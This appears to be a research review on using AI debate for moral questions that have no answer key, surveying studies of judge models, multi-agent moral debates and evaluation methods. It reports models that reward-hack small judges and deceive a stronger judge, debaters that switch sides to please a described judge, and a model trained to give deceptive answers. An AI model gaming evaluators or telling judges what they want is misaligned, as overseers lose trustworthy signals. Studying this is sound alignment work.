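For tasks without checkable answers, the DeepMind team suggest replacing the answer key with a stronger judge that is kept out of training. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried something similar, without a debate opponent, in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They trained small judges to imitate a stronger one, trained other models to score well with the small judges, and then had the stronger judge score the results. When the small judges gave scores without reasoning first, the stronger judge's scores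 eventually fell while the training rewards kept rising, which showed that the models were exploiting the small judges.

When the small judges did reason first, the stronger judge gave the trained models very high scores. But when the researchers read the outputs, they found that the models had learned to deceive the stronger judge too. The tricks were blatant enough to recognise without an answer key. A subtly one-sided moral argument would be much harder to spot, and some readers might agree with it.

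In debate training, a few mistakes by the judge can also lead to many more by the model being trained. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, studied a learner that answers a series of questions and sees only the verdict on each debate, never the right answer. They showed that for some problems, the best possible learner makes at most $d$ mistakes if the judge is always right, but every learner makes on the order of $d \times k$ mistakes if the judge can be wrong in $k$ rounds. For example, if $d$ is 10 and the judge is wrong in 1% of rounds, the learner could be wrong in about 10%, ignoring a constant factor.

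In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees an answer after each question, the best learners make at most about

$$k + \sqrt{kL} + L$$

mistakes if $k$ of those answers are wrong, again ignoring constant factors. Here $L$ measures how hard the problem is. Over a long series of questions, this comes to about one mistake for each wrong answer. The result for debate is a worst case, and real training may be much more forgiving. But on a moral question nobody could count the judge's errors in the first place.

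None of the rewards in DeepMind's debate runs came from the answer key, so a developer could use the same method on moral questions. But the team did use the key to decide how to set up the training. By checking results against it, they found that accuracy collapsed without a word limit. They also found that either having the judge compare pairs of solutions or making the generator number its steps did worse than the simple baseline. A team working on moral questions could try the same variations but, without an answer key, wouldn't know which to keep.

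Even without an answer key, researchers would notice some problems, such as a critic that wins almost every debate. In mathematics, that is good evidence that something has gone wrong. But a critic debating who should get the last ventilator might have a serious objection to almost any answer, so a high win rate wouldn't be clear evidence that it was exploiting the judge.

They could also copy the settings that worked for mathematics and hope that accuracy stays stable. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* says the most critical open question is whether the benefits transfer to questions without verifiable answers. It warns that judges may find it much harder to tell persuasive or flattering arguments from sound ones on subjective questions.

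Even if training stabilized, the model might have learned the judge's mistake. Suppose the judge accepts that younger patients should always come first, and no critic's argument changes its verdict. The generator would learn to defend that view, and its reward would level off whether or not the view is right.

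## Debates on moral questions

Few researchers have run debates on questions without known answers. Those who have could still record which side won, how often debaters changed their minds and whether the verdict depended on who spoke first. Nearly all of these experiments used only language models, and most had no judge, so the debaters had to reach a verdict among themselves.

### Belief as a stand-in for truth

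Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, found a way to test, without an answer key, Irving and colleagues' hypothesis that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. The test requires knowing which debater is lying, and they point out that a lie is something the speaker believes to be false. A debater who sincerely defends a wrong answer is therefore not lying, and may argue just as well as an opponent who is right. So they replaced the false side of each question with the side the debater did not believe, and tested whether debaters win more often when they argue for their own view.

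Most of the initial 300 questions came from MoralChoice, a set of moral scenarios, some deliberately ambiguous. The rest were scenarios from cognitive science papers and contentious questions such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. In one scenario, a teacher sees a student cheating in an exam, knows that the student has had a hard time and needs to pass, and must decide whether to ignore the cheating.

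The debaters were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each model answered every question five times, and the researchers treated its most common answer as its belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped any on which at least one model's answer changed, which left 145 questions.

The filter makes sense, because an answer that changes with the wording is hardly a belief. But it probably also removed many of the hardest dilemmas. The remaining ones include whether a judge should take a bribe and whether to make fun of a stranger's height, which few people would find difficult. Carro and colleagues also call their measure of belief relatively weak. Their instructions ruled out neutral answers, so a model with no view still had to pick a side.

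### Debaters chose sides to suit the judge

In some of the debates, one model chose which side to defend and its opponent got the other. Before choosing, the model read a description of the judge that was written to conflict with the model's own belief. A model that put duty above revenge, for example, might read that the judge was vindictive and sympathised with vigilantes. The models often switched to the side this judge would presumably prefer. Without a description of the judge, they rarely abandoned their own view.

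The actual judge was Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker model that was told to be objective and given no personality to play. The experiment therefore shows that debaters will change sides to please an audience, but it does not show that changing sides helps them win.

Open debate is attractive for moral questions because nobody needs an answer key to assign the sides. Kenton and colleagues could treat the side a model chose as its own answer because they had asked it only the question. But if a model knows who will judge a debate about euthanasia, its choice of side may reflect the judge's views more than the answer it would otherwise give.

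### Sincere debaters won more often

All four models were more persuasive when they defended what they believed, in both debate and consultancy. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the hypothesis that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

A simpler explanation is that the judge already agreed with them. It decided each scenario many times, with different models arguing and the sides swapped, but mostly gave the same answer.

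| Format | Verdicts per scenario | Average share of verdicts for the judge's most common answer | Expected from a coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 8 | 77.7% | 64% |
| Debate, speaking in turn | 12 | 85.9% | 61% |
| Debate, writing at the same time | 24 | 84.5% | 58% |

The last column is above 50% because even coin flips usually land on one side more often than the other. In consultancy, each answer had an adviser arguing for it in half of the sessions, so a judge who always agreed with the adviser would have scored 50%. To score 77.7%, the judge must have rejected the adviser more than half the time when the adviser argued against the judge's usual answer. Carro and colleagues suspect that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial role.

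The debaters also seem to have shared many moral views. For example, they put the law first whenever obeying it conflicted with keeping a promise. If the judge held the same views, which is likely for models trained in similar ways, a debater defending its own belief was usually defending the judge's belief too. In the extreme case where the debaters and the judge all favoured the same answer to every question, sincere debaters would have won 84.5% of the debates in which both sides wrote at the same time, even if sincerity did not improve their arguments.

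Another possible explanation is that the side the models believed had better arguments, and the judge recognised this. The researchers didn't ask the judge for its answers before the debates, so they can't tell these explanations apart.

The results for individual models also suggest that the side mattered more than the debater. When both sides wrote at the same time, each pair of models debated every scenario twice, switching sides, for a total of 870 match-ups. Only 185 seem to have had a winner. In the rest, neither model came out ahead, probably in most cases because the same side won whichever model defended it.

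OpenAI's o3 was clearly the strongest debater, winning 80% of its debates against Gemini 2.0 Flash and 61% against Claude Sonnet 4. These win rates measure only persuasiveness, because o3 defended both answers to every question. If one answer was correct, o3 argued for it exactly half the time.

The researchers also asked another model, GPT-5-chat, to compare arguments that the same debater had written for each side of a scenario. They didn't tell it which side the debater believed. It rated the arguments that contradicted the debater's belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence (p < 0.0001 for each).

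Carro and colleagues suggest that this may be because lying takes people more effort and leads them to tell more elaborate stories, though they aren't sure the same is true of models. Perhaps the less popular side of a dilemma needs more explaining. Either way, the side with the better-rated arguments tended to lose. The judge may have paid little attention to the quality of the arguments, or the ratings may not have measured what made an argument good.

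### Speaking second was an advantage

When the debaters took turns, the second speaker could answer the first speaker's argument in every round and had the last word. For each pair of models, the researchers ran 290 debates and let each model open half of them. In five of the six pairs, the second speaker won significantly more than the roughly 145 debates expected if order made no difference.

This result is informative even without an answer key. Suppose a judge decides that the teacher should report the student, but decides the opposite when the debaters speak in the other order. The facts of the case are the same, so even someone who thinks there is no right answer has reason to object to a verdict that depends on which model went first.

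A debater who speaks second can write a rebuttal, so changing the order also changes the arguments. But this extra chance to reply comes from the rules, not the merits of the debater's case. Having both debaters write at the same time removes this advantage, and the researchers could then also show the judge the arguments in both orders and average the results.

But passing such a test is weak evidence that a verdict is right, because a judge who ignored the debate and always decided by prejudice would also show no order effect.

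### Assigning blame without a judge

In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025), the debaters had to agree on a verdict themselves. The questions came from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", where people describe a dispute from their own lives and ask whether they were in the wrong. Sachdeva and van Nuenen chose the 1,000 posts on which commenters disagreed most, out of 3,272 from early 2025. Experimenters using QuALITY did roughly the opposite and kept the questions on which readers agreed.

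The models could blame the person who wrote the post, the other party, both or neither, or say that they needed more information. The first set of debates used GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. In each debate, two of them each gave a verdict and an explanation without seeing the other's. If they disagreed, each read the other's response and answered again, for up to four rounds. Depending on the pair, they agreed immediately on 53% to 66% of the dilemmas and never agreed on 9% to 17%.

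GPT-4.1 hardly ever changed its verdict. Against Gemini, it did so on six of 1,000 dilemmas, while Gemini changed its verdict on 412. The two models initially disagreed on 464 dilemmas, so Gemini gave up its first verdict in almost nine out of ten disagreements. They eventually agreed on 290 of the 464, and in at least 284 of those cases they settled on GPT-4.1's initial verdict.

On these dilemmas, GPT-4.1 and Gemini nearly always ended up with GPT-4.1's opinion. Someone who saw only the final verdicts might think instead that the two models had reached the same conclusion through discussion. GPT-4.1 was also much more lenient, clearing the person who wrote the post in about 80% of dilemmas in the first round, compared with about 50% for Gemini.

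### A stubborn model became a compliant one

The pattern changed when the models answered in turn and could see the verdicts already given in that round. When Claude went first, GPT-4.1 agreed immediately nearly 90% of the time. When GPT-4.1 went first, Claude agreed immediately only about 40% of the time, less often than when the two answered independently (66%).

Sachdeva and van Nuenen separated two tendencies with a statistical model. For each verdict $v$ that a model $m$ could give on a dilemma $d$, it calculates a score:

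$$s_v = \theta_{mv} + \phi_{dv} + \alpha_m R_v + \gamma_m^{\text{prev}} P_v + \gamma_m^{\text{within}} W_v$$

A higher score makes the verdict more likely. The first two terms measure how much the model favours that verdict in general and how well the verdict fits the dilemma. $R_v$ is 1 if the model gave the same verdict in the previous round and 0 otherwise, so $\alpha_m$ measures stubbornness. $P_v$ counts how often the verdict came up in earlier rounds, and $W_v$ counts how often it came up in the current round. Their coefficients measure conformity.

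| Model | Share of dilemmas on which it changed its verdict (answering at the same time) | Change in the odds of a verdict if the model gave it last round | Change in the odds for each model that already gave it this round |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.6–3.1% | × 8.3 | × 9.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28–34% | × 4.4 | × 1.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 33–41% | × 2.8 | × 5.2 |

GPT-4.1 changed its verdicts least often of all the models and also conformed most to the verdicts of others. It seems to have stuck to a verdict once it had given one, but readily adopted another debater's if it saw that first. DeepSeek-V3.2, which Sachdeva and van Nuenen tested separately, changed its verdicts about as rarely as GPT-4.1 but didn't conform to verdicts given before its own.

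When all three models took turns, they agreed on virtually every dilemma, but their verdicts depended on the order in which they spoke. When GPT-4.1 spoke first and Claude last, the group cleared the person who wrote the post more than 70% of the time. This effect disappeared when Claude spoke second.

The models had instructions to make finding the "correct verdict" their top priority and not to change their answer just to reach agreement. When new instructions gave agreement and correctness equal weight, all three models revised their verdicts more often but didn't agree more often. GPT-4.1 was still the least flexible.

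Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each experiment only once, and some individual verdicts would presumably have changed on a second run, even with the same order. This variation probably doesn't explain the large differences across 1,000 dilemmas. The models are also now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, found that newer models, including several versions of GPT-5.6, changed their answers much less. Groups of two or three models answered 50 political and social questions independently, then debated them. Between 92% and 97% of the models' final answers matched their initial ones.

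How agreeable the models sounded did change with their instructions. They reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of replies when told to look for common ground that turn, but in 10% to 19% when told to challenge the other side. A researcher who measured only the debaters' stated agreement would therefore mostly have measured the effect of those instructions.

### Groups made more utilitarian judgements

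Discussion can also shift moral judgements in one direction. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) gave six models moral dilemmas and had them rate, from 1 to 7, how acceptable it is to break a moral rule for the greater good. Each model first rated each dilemma alone. Two or three copies of the model then discussed the dilemma for six rounds and were told to work towards a shared judgement. Afterwards, each copy gave a final rating in private.

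After discussion, the groups gave more utilitarian answers, which put more weight on total benefit and less on the rule, in dilemmas where someone has to harm a person directly, such as by pushing one person to their death to save five. The odds that a rating in these dilemmas would fall above any given point on the scale were about 1.8 times as high as before. All six models showed the effect, although GPT-4.1 did so only in groups of three. There was no significant change in dilemmas where the harm was less direct, such as flipping a switch that kills one person and saves several.

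It's hard to say how much of this shift came from the discussion itself. The groups had six rounds to reconsider and the single models had no equivalent, so some of the shift may just come from thinking for longer. The explanation also seems to vary between models. Some became more willing to break rules in general, while others became more willing only when the benefit was large.

A utilitarian might welcome the change, while a doctor who thinks it is always wrong to kill a patient would find it alarming. Comparing the models with people doesn't settle whether the change is an improvement either, because psychologists have found a similar change in human groups. A researcher who used human judgements as the answer key would have to choose between what people say alone and what they say after talking to each other.

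### How much an agreement is worth

Some of these results might suggest that the models found each other's reasons convincing. Sachdeva and van Nuenen had another model list up to five values that each explanation appealed to, such as honesty or personal autonomy. The overlap in values grew by 30% to 60% among pairs that initially disagreed but later reached a shared verdict, compared with 6% to 17% among pairs that never agreed.

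But models may settle on an answer before they write their reasoning. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, ran debates between three copies of the same small model on 2,400 questions, including 800 about values and morality. In one test, they took cases where a model changed its answer after reading the others' responses, and made it answer before it had written any reasoning. Depending on the model, 49% to 65% of these immediate answers matched the one it would eventually give, compared with 13% to 35% when a model changed its answer after reconsidering alone.

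This means that a model's own written explanation is poor evidence of how it reached its new verdict. But the models still responded to arguments. On the questions about values, reading the others' reasoning without their answers influenced them roughly twice as much as reading the answers without the reasoning.

Batra and colleagues also estimated how much independent judgement was left after a debate, using questions with known answers. If $\rho$ is the correlation between whether one copy is right and whether another is, three copies are worth

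$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{3}{1+2\rho}$$

independent voters. This equals 3 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. On questions where the copies had initially disagreed, they were worth only 1.02 to 1.07 voters after twelve rounds of debate, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 when each reconsidered alone. Shorter debates of three rounds made the majority verdict about one percentage point more accurate at best than a simple vote beforehand, while all three copies agreed on a wrong answer 3 to 7 points more often than when they reconsidered alone.

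Nobody can calculate $\rho$ for moral questions, because it depends on which answers are right. The models tested were also small, and other models may stay more independent. But these debates produced agreement by making the models depend on one another, and there is no obvious reason moral questions would be different. If three models discuss who should get the last ventilator and agree, their agreement may be little better as evidence than one model's opinion.

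### Studies with people

As of early December 2026, no published study has turned up in which people judged two-sided AI debates on moral questions. Carro and colleagues used human judges in their later experiments, but on factual topics. The closest studies are about political debates or about people who heard only one side.

In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) collected 192 debates about how far the British government should intervene in healthcare, immigration and welfare. The debaters were 13 students and nine AI systems built on three language models. More than 3,000 people then read pairs of short extracts and said which speaker was more persuasive. All nine AI systems ranked above every student.

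The readers didn't say which side was right or whether they had changed their minds, so the study doesn't show how debate affects people's verdicts. They often disagreed about individual extracts, but left-leaning and right-leaning readers produced similar overall rankings. Persuasiveness can evidently be measured even among people who disagree about the answer.

Robinson and colleagues compared this ranking with one based on who won each debate under formal rules. A student came first in the formal ranking, and the AI systems did much worse. The researchers conclude that sounding persuasive is different from arguing well. Their formal ranking is weak evidence for this conclusion, though it may be true. A debater lost by conceding the opponent's claim or withdrawing its own, and the AI systems themselves judged whether this had happened. A debater could therefore do well by stubbornly refusing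 to admit defeat.

In *Value-Rich, Differently Organized* (2026), people assessed debate texts without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them, but the study was about the values the texts expressed. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) studied people who got advice from AI systems on moral dilemmas. The researchers repeatedly told these participants that there were no right or wrong answers.

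Other experiments show that a single AI system can change people's moral judgements. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), participants said whether it was acceptable to sacrifice one person to save several, then read an AI-written argument against their answer. About 32% reversed their judgement when the sacrifice meant flipping a switch, and 37% did when it meant pushing someone off a footbridge. The study did not compare these arguments with ones written by people, so the reversals may have little to do with the arguments being written by AI.

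In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), people's moral views shifted toward those of the model they talked to, whether it was built to put moral duties first or to be utilitarian. Each shift was about 0.7 standard deviations relative to a control group, which is fairly large for an experiment of this kind. Neither study had a second model argue the opposing side, so they can't show how many people would have kept their original view if a model had defended it.

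## Measuring debate without an answer key

Researchers who run debates on moral questions can still count how many judges change sides. Suppose that a debate moves a net share $m$ of the judges to one side of each question, and that this is the right side on a share $q$ of the questions. Accuracy rises by $m$ on those questions and falls by $m$ on the rest, so the average change is

$$qm - (1-q)m = m(2q-1)$$

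If $m$ is 10 percentage points, judges' accuracy rises by 7 points when $q$ is 0.85, stays the same when $q$ is 0.5, and falls by 4 points when $q$ is 0.3. An observer without an answer key can't tell these cases apart, because they see $m$ but not $q$.

The formula assumes that debate moves the same share of judges whether it favors the right answer or the wrong one. If it moved 15% of judges in the first case and 5% in the second, accuracy would rise by 5 points even with $q$ at 0.5. Without an answer key, researchers can't measure that difference either. If moral questions have no right answers, $q$ is undefined for them.

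The results for two of the model judges tested by Carro and colleagues show how much can depend on $q$. When neither judge had an assigned belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, though Claude Sonnet 4's drop could be due to chance (p = 0.068). Without the answer key, an observer would have seen only that some of each judge's verdicts had changed.

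In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell suggest that debate may amplify the judge's existing tendencies. A biased judge who is willing to adjust could become fairer once a debater points out the bias, while one who enjoys hearing the bias confirmed could become more biased. They suspect that debate works for judges above some threshold of ability and fails below it, though they call this only an intuition. If they are right, $m$ could be large on both sides of the threshold.

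Some substitutes for an answer key can show that a debate procedure is bad but not that it is good. If judges reach opposite verdicts when nothing relevant has changed, something has gone wrong, but consistent verdicts can still be wrong. Researchers propose other substitutes, such as whether judges come to agree, as signs of a good procedure. Using these signs in ethics requires assuming that they correlate with accuracy on moral questions.

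### Verdicts that contradict each other

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) looked for mistakes in answers that nobody could mark. They used questions whose right answers must be related in a known way, even if the answers themselves are unknown. For example, a forecaster who gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. A model that breaks this rule has at least one of the two probabilities wrong, although nobody can say which.

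They found such mistakes even in Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess better than any person. In rare cases, it gave a player very different chances of winning after they rotated or mirrored the board, which made no difference to the game. GPT-4's forecasts were much less consistent. Rewording a question changed its forecast by more than 20 percentage points in 12.5% of cases. They also asked GPT-3.5 whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects. In 78 cases, it refused bail given the suspect's original criminal record but granted it given a worse one.

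A researcher could test moral debates by swapping the speakers, rewording the question or changing the patients' names. Suppose the researcher runs every debate twice, in both speaking orders, and the judges move in opposite directions on a share $f$ of the questions. On each of these, one of the two movements must have been towards the wrong side. Over both runs, this means that

$$\frac{f}{2} \le q \le 1-\frac{f}{2}$$

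If $f$ is 0.2, $q$ could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9. With $m$ at 10 points, debate could be making judges anywhere from 8 points less accurate to 8 points more accurate. Even if every result depended on the speaking order, $q$ would be exactly 0.5, so this test can't show that debate does more harm than good. A perfect pass is even less informative, because $q$ could have any value when $f$ is zero.

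Some moral debates have already failed this test, because the debater who spoke second had an advantage. But two debates on the same question can end differently by chance, so the researcher should repeat some debates without changing anything. Fluri and colleagues did this with their forecasts, asking the same question four times. Chance explained less than a fifth of the large shifts they had found after rewording questions.

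It matters which words the researcher changes. In another experiment, Fluri and colleagues tested a model that predicts whether a legal case involves a human rights violation. Rewording a random fact rarely changed the model's prediction, but rewording the fact it had relied on most flipped half of its "no violation" predictions. In a moral debate, the equivalent would be to reword the consideration the judge gave as the main reason for the verdict.

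In ethics, however, people may disagree about whether two descriptions are equivalent. The ventilator question might be worded as whether a doctor may let a patient die, or as whether the doctor may kill the patient by switching off the machine. A judge who answers the two versions differently may have been fooled by the wording, or may think that killing is worse than letting die. Even the bail test relies on the value judgement that a worse record should never help a suspect, although few people would dispute it.

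Models can also improve on one consistency test without becoming more consistent in general. Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider each forecasting question together with its opposite. The share of questions on which its two probabilities were badly inconsistent fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but the rate of large shifts after rewording rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Similarly, training debaters and judges to pass a test of speaking order might stop verdicts from depending on speaking order without improving them in any other way.

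### Errors planted on purpose

Many claims in moral debates can be checked against an answer key. A researcher could insert an error into a speech, such as a survival rate of 60% when the patient's records show 40%, or a principle that contradicts the debater's opening statement. The researcher would then count how often the opponent points out the error and how often the judge still believes the claim at the end.

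As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published such an experiment on moral debates. The bail test comes closest, because the researchers changed the suspect's record themselves and knew which way the decision shouldn't move. Liu and colleagues also altered one side of a debate, but they changed its style and left the facts alone.

Verdicts would be a poor measure of whether judges caught the error. A judge who thinks the younger patient should have the ventilator when the survival rate is 60% may think the same at 40%, and would be right not to change sides. Asking judges for the survival rate after the debate would be a better measure. Their answers can be checked against a key, so the researcher could also compare debate with a single adviser.

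If judges often ended up believing planted errors, that would be a good reason not to trust their moral verdicts from the same debates. Even if they caught nearly all of the errors, they might give too little weight to something that matters, such as the suffering of animals. Researchers can't plant a moral error in the same way unless they agree that it is an error. The errors they plant may also be easier to spot than the ones a trained debater would choose.

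### Opinions that harden and opinions that converge

Another test looks at how judges' opinions change. Someone who weighs evidence well shouldn't be able to predict which way the next piece will move them, because if they could, they should have moved already. Statisticians call this the martingale property. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, used it to measure how far models' opinions harden as they reason, by fitting the line

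$$\Delta b = \beta_1\, b_{\text{prior}} + \beta_0 + \varepsilon$$

where $b_{\text{prior}}$ is the model's belief at the start, from 0 to 1, $\Delta b$ is how much it changes, and $\varepsilon$ is the part of the change that the line doesn't explain. The score is $\beta_1$. If it is 0.1, a belief that starts 50 points higher will, on average, change by 5 points more in the upward direction. A positive score means that a model tends to become surer of whatever it already leaned towards.

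He and colleagues had models reason alone or debate a copy of themselves, while another model estimated their beliefs from the text. One set of topics came from a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change it, so many of the questions were about values. Beliefs hardened in this way across most of the models and subjects they tested.

A judge who ignores the debate gets a perfect score of zero, because their belief never changes. The score also doesn't detect a shift that is the same for every judge. If a debate made every judge 10 points more utilitarian, $\beta_0$ would be 0.1 and $\beta_1$ would still be zero. The score could therefore fail to detect the shift towards utilitarian answers that Keshmirian and colleagues found in groups of models, if the size of that shift didn't depend on the models' initial views.

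Researchers could instead recruit judges who disagree and see whether a debate brings them closer. This would catch debates that drive judges further apart. But judges can converge for bad reasons. When Carro and colleagues gave copies of Claude Sonnet 4 opposite beliefs, the gap in accuracy between them grew slightly after a debate but shrank from 81 to 54 points after consultancy, because the model tended to agree with its only adviser. A test of convergence would have favoured consultancy, even though it didn't make the model more accurate.

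Debaters may also converge out of habit. *The Social Laboratory* (2025) describes 362 debates between copies of a small Llama model, with a neutral moderator and no instruction to reach a consensus. The copies usually ended close to agreement after three rounds, and slightly closer after seven. If copies of a model converge on nearly every topic, their agreement on a particular moral question is weak evidence that the arguments were good.

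A debate can be good without producing agreement. If some moral disagreements survive reflective equilibrium, as Irving and Askell expect, a debate that ended every disagreement would be suspicious.

The two tests can also give conflicting results. If judges who start out confident on either side regularly drift towards the middle, they converge, but their changes of mind are predictable and their Martingale Score is negative. That would suggest that they started out too confident, but it wouldn't show whether the middle position was right.

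### Separate debates that agree

Irving and Askell treat a well-played debate as evidence about all the arguments the debaters could have made. Researchers can test this by running several debates on the same question. If the winner keeps changing, the debaters may be missing important arguments, or the judge may be deciding almost at random.

If the same side keeps winning, it could be because the judge keeps making the same mistake. Suppose each debate on a question independently reaches the right verdict with probability $p$. Two debates then agree with probability

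$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

The agreement rate is 82% whether $p$ is 0.9 or 0.1. Running more debates makes the estimate of agreement more precise, but can't show which value of $p$ is correct.

Using different models for each debate helps less when their mistakes are related, as they often are. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models substantially agree even when both are wrong, and that more accurate models have more closely related errors. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between them. As models improve, agreement between debates may therefore become more common but less informative.

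### How sure the judges are

Researchers could also keep only the verdicts that judges are confident about. On factual questions, confident judges were right more often in some debate experiments but not in others. Low confidence is still informative, because a debate that leaves everyone at 50% hasn't helped them decide.

Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, asked nine models factual and moral questions, then told them that experts or most people favoured the other answer. Under the strongest pressure, models abandoned 32% of the factual answers they had got right, but only 19% of those they had been more than 90% sure of. On moral questions, they abandoned 37% of their answers, and 41% of those they had been more than 90% sure of. Models were more likely to keep factual answers they were sure of, but not moral ones, which is a reason to be more careful with moral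 questions.

The models were reacting to pressure without any argument, and a few of them may have given most of the most confident answers. People judging debates may behave differently. Testing whether their confident moral verdicts survive a second debate would be easy and wouldn't require an answer key.

### Scoring people against other people's answers

Economists have studied how to reward honest answers that nobody can check. In 2004, Drazen Prelec proposed a method called the Bayesian truth serum, in which people give their own answer and also predict how others will answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted. For answer $k$, this part of the score is

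$$\log\frac{\bar{x}_k}{\bar{y}_k}$$

where $\bar{x}_k$ is the share of people who gave the answer and $\bar{y}_k$ is the share they predicted, taken as a geometric average. People also earn points for accurate predictions. Suppose 40% of judges would give the ventilator to the younger patient, but judges had predicted only 30%. That answer scores about 0.29, even though most judges rejected it. If judges had predicted 70% for the opposite answer and 60% gave it, it scores about −0.15.

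The method relies on people treating their own opinion as a clue to what others think. If they do, and the group is large, honest answers give the best expected score. MIT's *bayesian truth serum* page mentions applications to art, chess, medical diagnosis and political forecasting. For moral debates, the method could discourage judges from giving a verdict just because it sounds respectable. But it rewards judges for sincerity even if their moral views are terrible.

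Prelec and two colleagues later used the same kind of predictions to find the right answer to a factual question. Most people wrongly think that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Those who know better usually also know that most people get it wrong, so the right answer is more popular than people predicted. An opponent of slavery in 1750 would also have known that most people disagreed, but so would someone with a bizarre moral theory. If either view were more popular than predicted, this would show that people had underestimated its support, but the view could still be wrong.

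Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted a related method, called peer prediction, to language models. Several models answer the same question. A small model, called the expert, then tries to predict one model's answer with and without seeing another's. The answer it sees scores

$$\log \Pr(A_t \mid A_s) - \log \Pr(A_t)$$

where $A_s$ is the answer the expert sees and $A_t$ is the one it predicts. An informative answer should make the other answers easier to predict. They proved that if all the models start with the same beliefs about how answers are related, none can gain by being the only one to answer dishonestly. With a large enough pool of models, this remains approximately true even when those beliefs differ.

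Peer prediction worked well in some of their tests. They first trained a model with 8 billion parameters to give deceptive answers, then used peer prediction scores to train it again. The model recovered most of its lost accuracy, although the expert was about 60 times smaller. Having a model with 7 billion parameters judge the answers directly worked less well.

How closely the scores matched accuracy depended a lot on the subject.

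| Subject | Correlation between score and accuracy |
|---|---|
| Biology | 0.82 |
| Mathematics | 0.80 |
| Physics | 0.75 |
| All science and technical subjects | 0.66 |
| All other subjects | 0.33 |
| Humanities | 0.02 |
| General knowledge | −0.56 |

Higher scores were almost unrelated to accuracy in the humanities, and went with lower accuracy in general knowledge. Peer prediction was also better at catching deception in scientific subjects, which Qiu and colleagues suspect is because models' starting beliefs differ less there. If so, moral questions are likely to be among the harder cases.

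The method can also score deceptive models above honest ones, as it did in one test with four models when at least half were deceptive. Results were better with a much smaller expert, but mixed when three of the four models were deceptive. The proof has a more basic limit for moral questions because it is about whether models report what they believe. If they all learned the same moral prejudice from their training data, they could report it honestly and score well.

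### Moral questions almost everyone answers alike

Some moral questions have something close to an answer key. Nearly everyone agrees, for example, that it is wrong to torture someone for fun. If judges often abandoned that view after a debate, we could recognize the failure without a theory of ethics. But such questions can show little improvement. If 98% of judges give the accepted answer beforehand, debate can raise that share by at most 2 percentage points but could lower it by 98.

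In 2018, Irving and colleagues suggested a version with more room for improvement, which would test debate on moral questions where the judge is biased. They thought questions about fairness and bias might be suitable. For example, researchers could find judges who treat two equally qualified job applicants differently because of their race, and see whether a debate corrects them. Most people would accept the answer key here. Even if the debate succeeded, we still wouldn't know how debate affects judges on abortion, where neither side accepts that it is the biased one.

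Experimenters have already used consensus as an answer key for models, though not in debates like these. Kim and Flanigan took their moral questions from ETHICS, a set of short questions, labelled by people, on topics such as justice and everyday right and wrong. They counted pressure towards the label as helpful and pressure away from it as misleading. On factual questions, models corrected 40% of their wrong answers under helpful pressure and gave up 32% of their right ones under misleading pressure. On moral questions, both figures were 37%.

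This looks like a large $m$ with $q$ close to 0.5 in the calculation above, but it may only mean that the labels were unrelated to the models' answers. Before any pressure, the models matched the ETHICS labels only 50.3% of the time, which is no better than guessing. If the labels had nothing to do with how the models answered, "helpful" and "misleading" would be arbitrary names, and the two rates should be about equal anyway.

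Models seem to have learned something about the ETHICS answers, so the labels probably did not cause the guessing in Kim and Flanigan's study. It may have come from how they presented the questions. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) had models label moral questions without human help, using an algorithm that looks for the set of labels that fit together best. On ETHICS and another collection of moral judgements, these labels matched the human ones better than ordinary chatbots' answers did. Training a model on the algorithm's labels worked at least as well as training it on the human labels.

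Coherence may be a less promising substitute for an answer key than this result suggests. The models had learned from enormous amounts of human writing, so their most coherent set of answers would resemble what most people think. A model trained only on the writing of slaveholders might find a coherent set of answers that defends slavery.

### Disputes that later generations settled

Researchers could avoid depending on current opinion by using moral disputes that were once open and now seem closed. For example, judges with the views of 1750 would hear a debate about slavery, and researchers would score their verdicts against the answer that people later accepted. But nobody alive holds those views as people did then, and modern training text reveals how the dispute ended. The experiment would need models trained on text that doesn't reveal the outcome.

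Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained models for this sort of purpose in *ProgressGym*, using texts written between 1221 and 2022 to make two models for each of nine centuries. They described each model's values on 19 scales. In one task, an algorithm learns from the values of successive centuries and scores better the closer it comes to the values of later ones. In some tests, algorithms that extrapolated past changes did better than ones that just kept up with current values, but in others they did worse. The researchers call these results exploratory, and none of the tests involved a debate.

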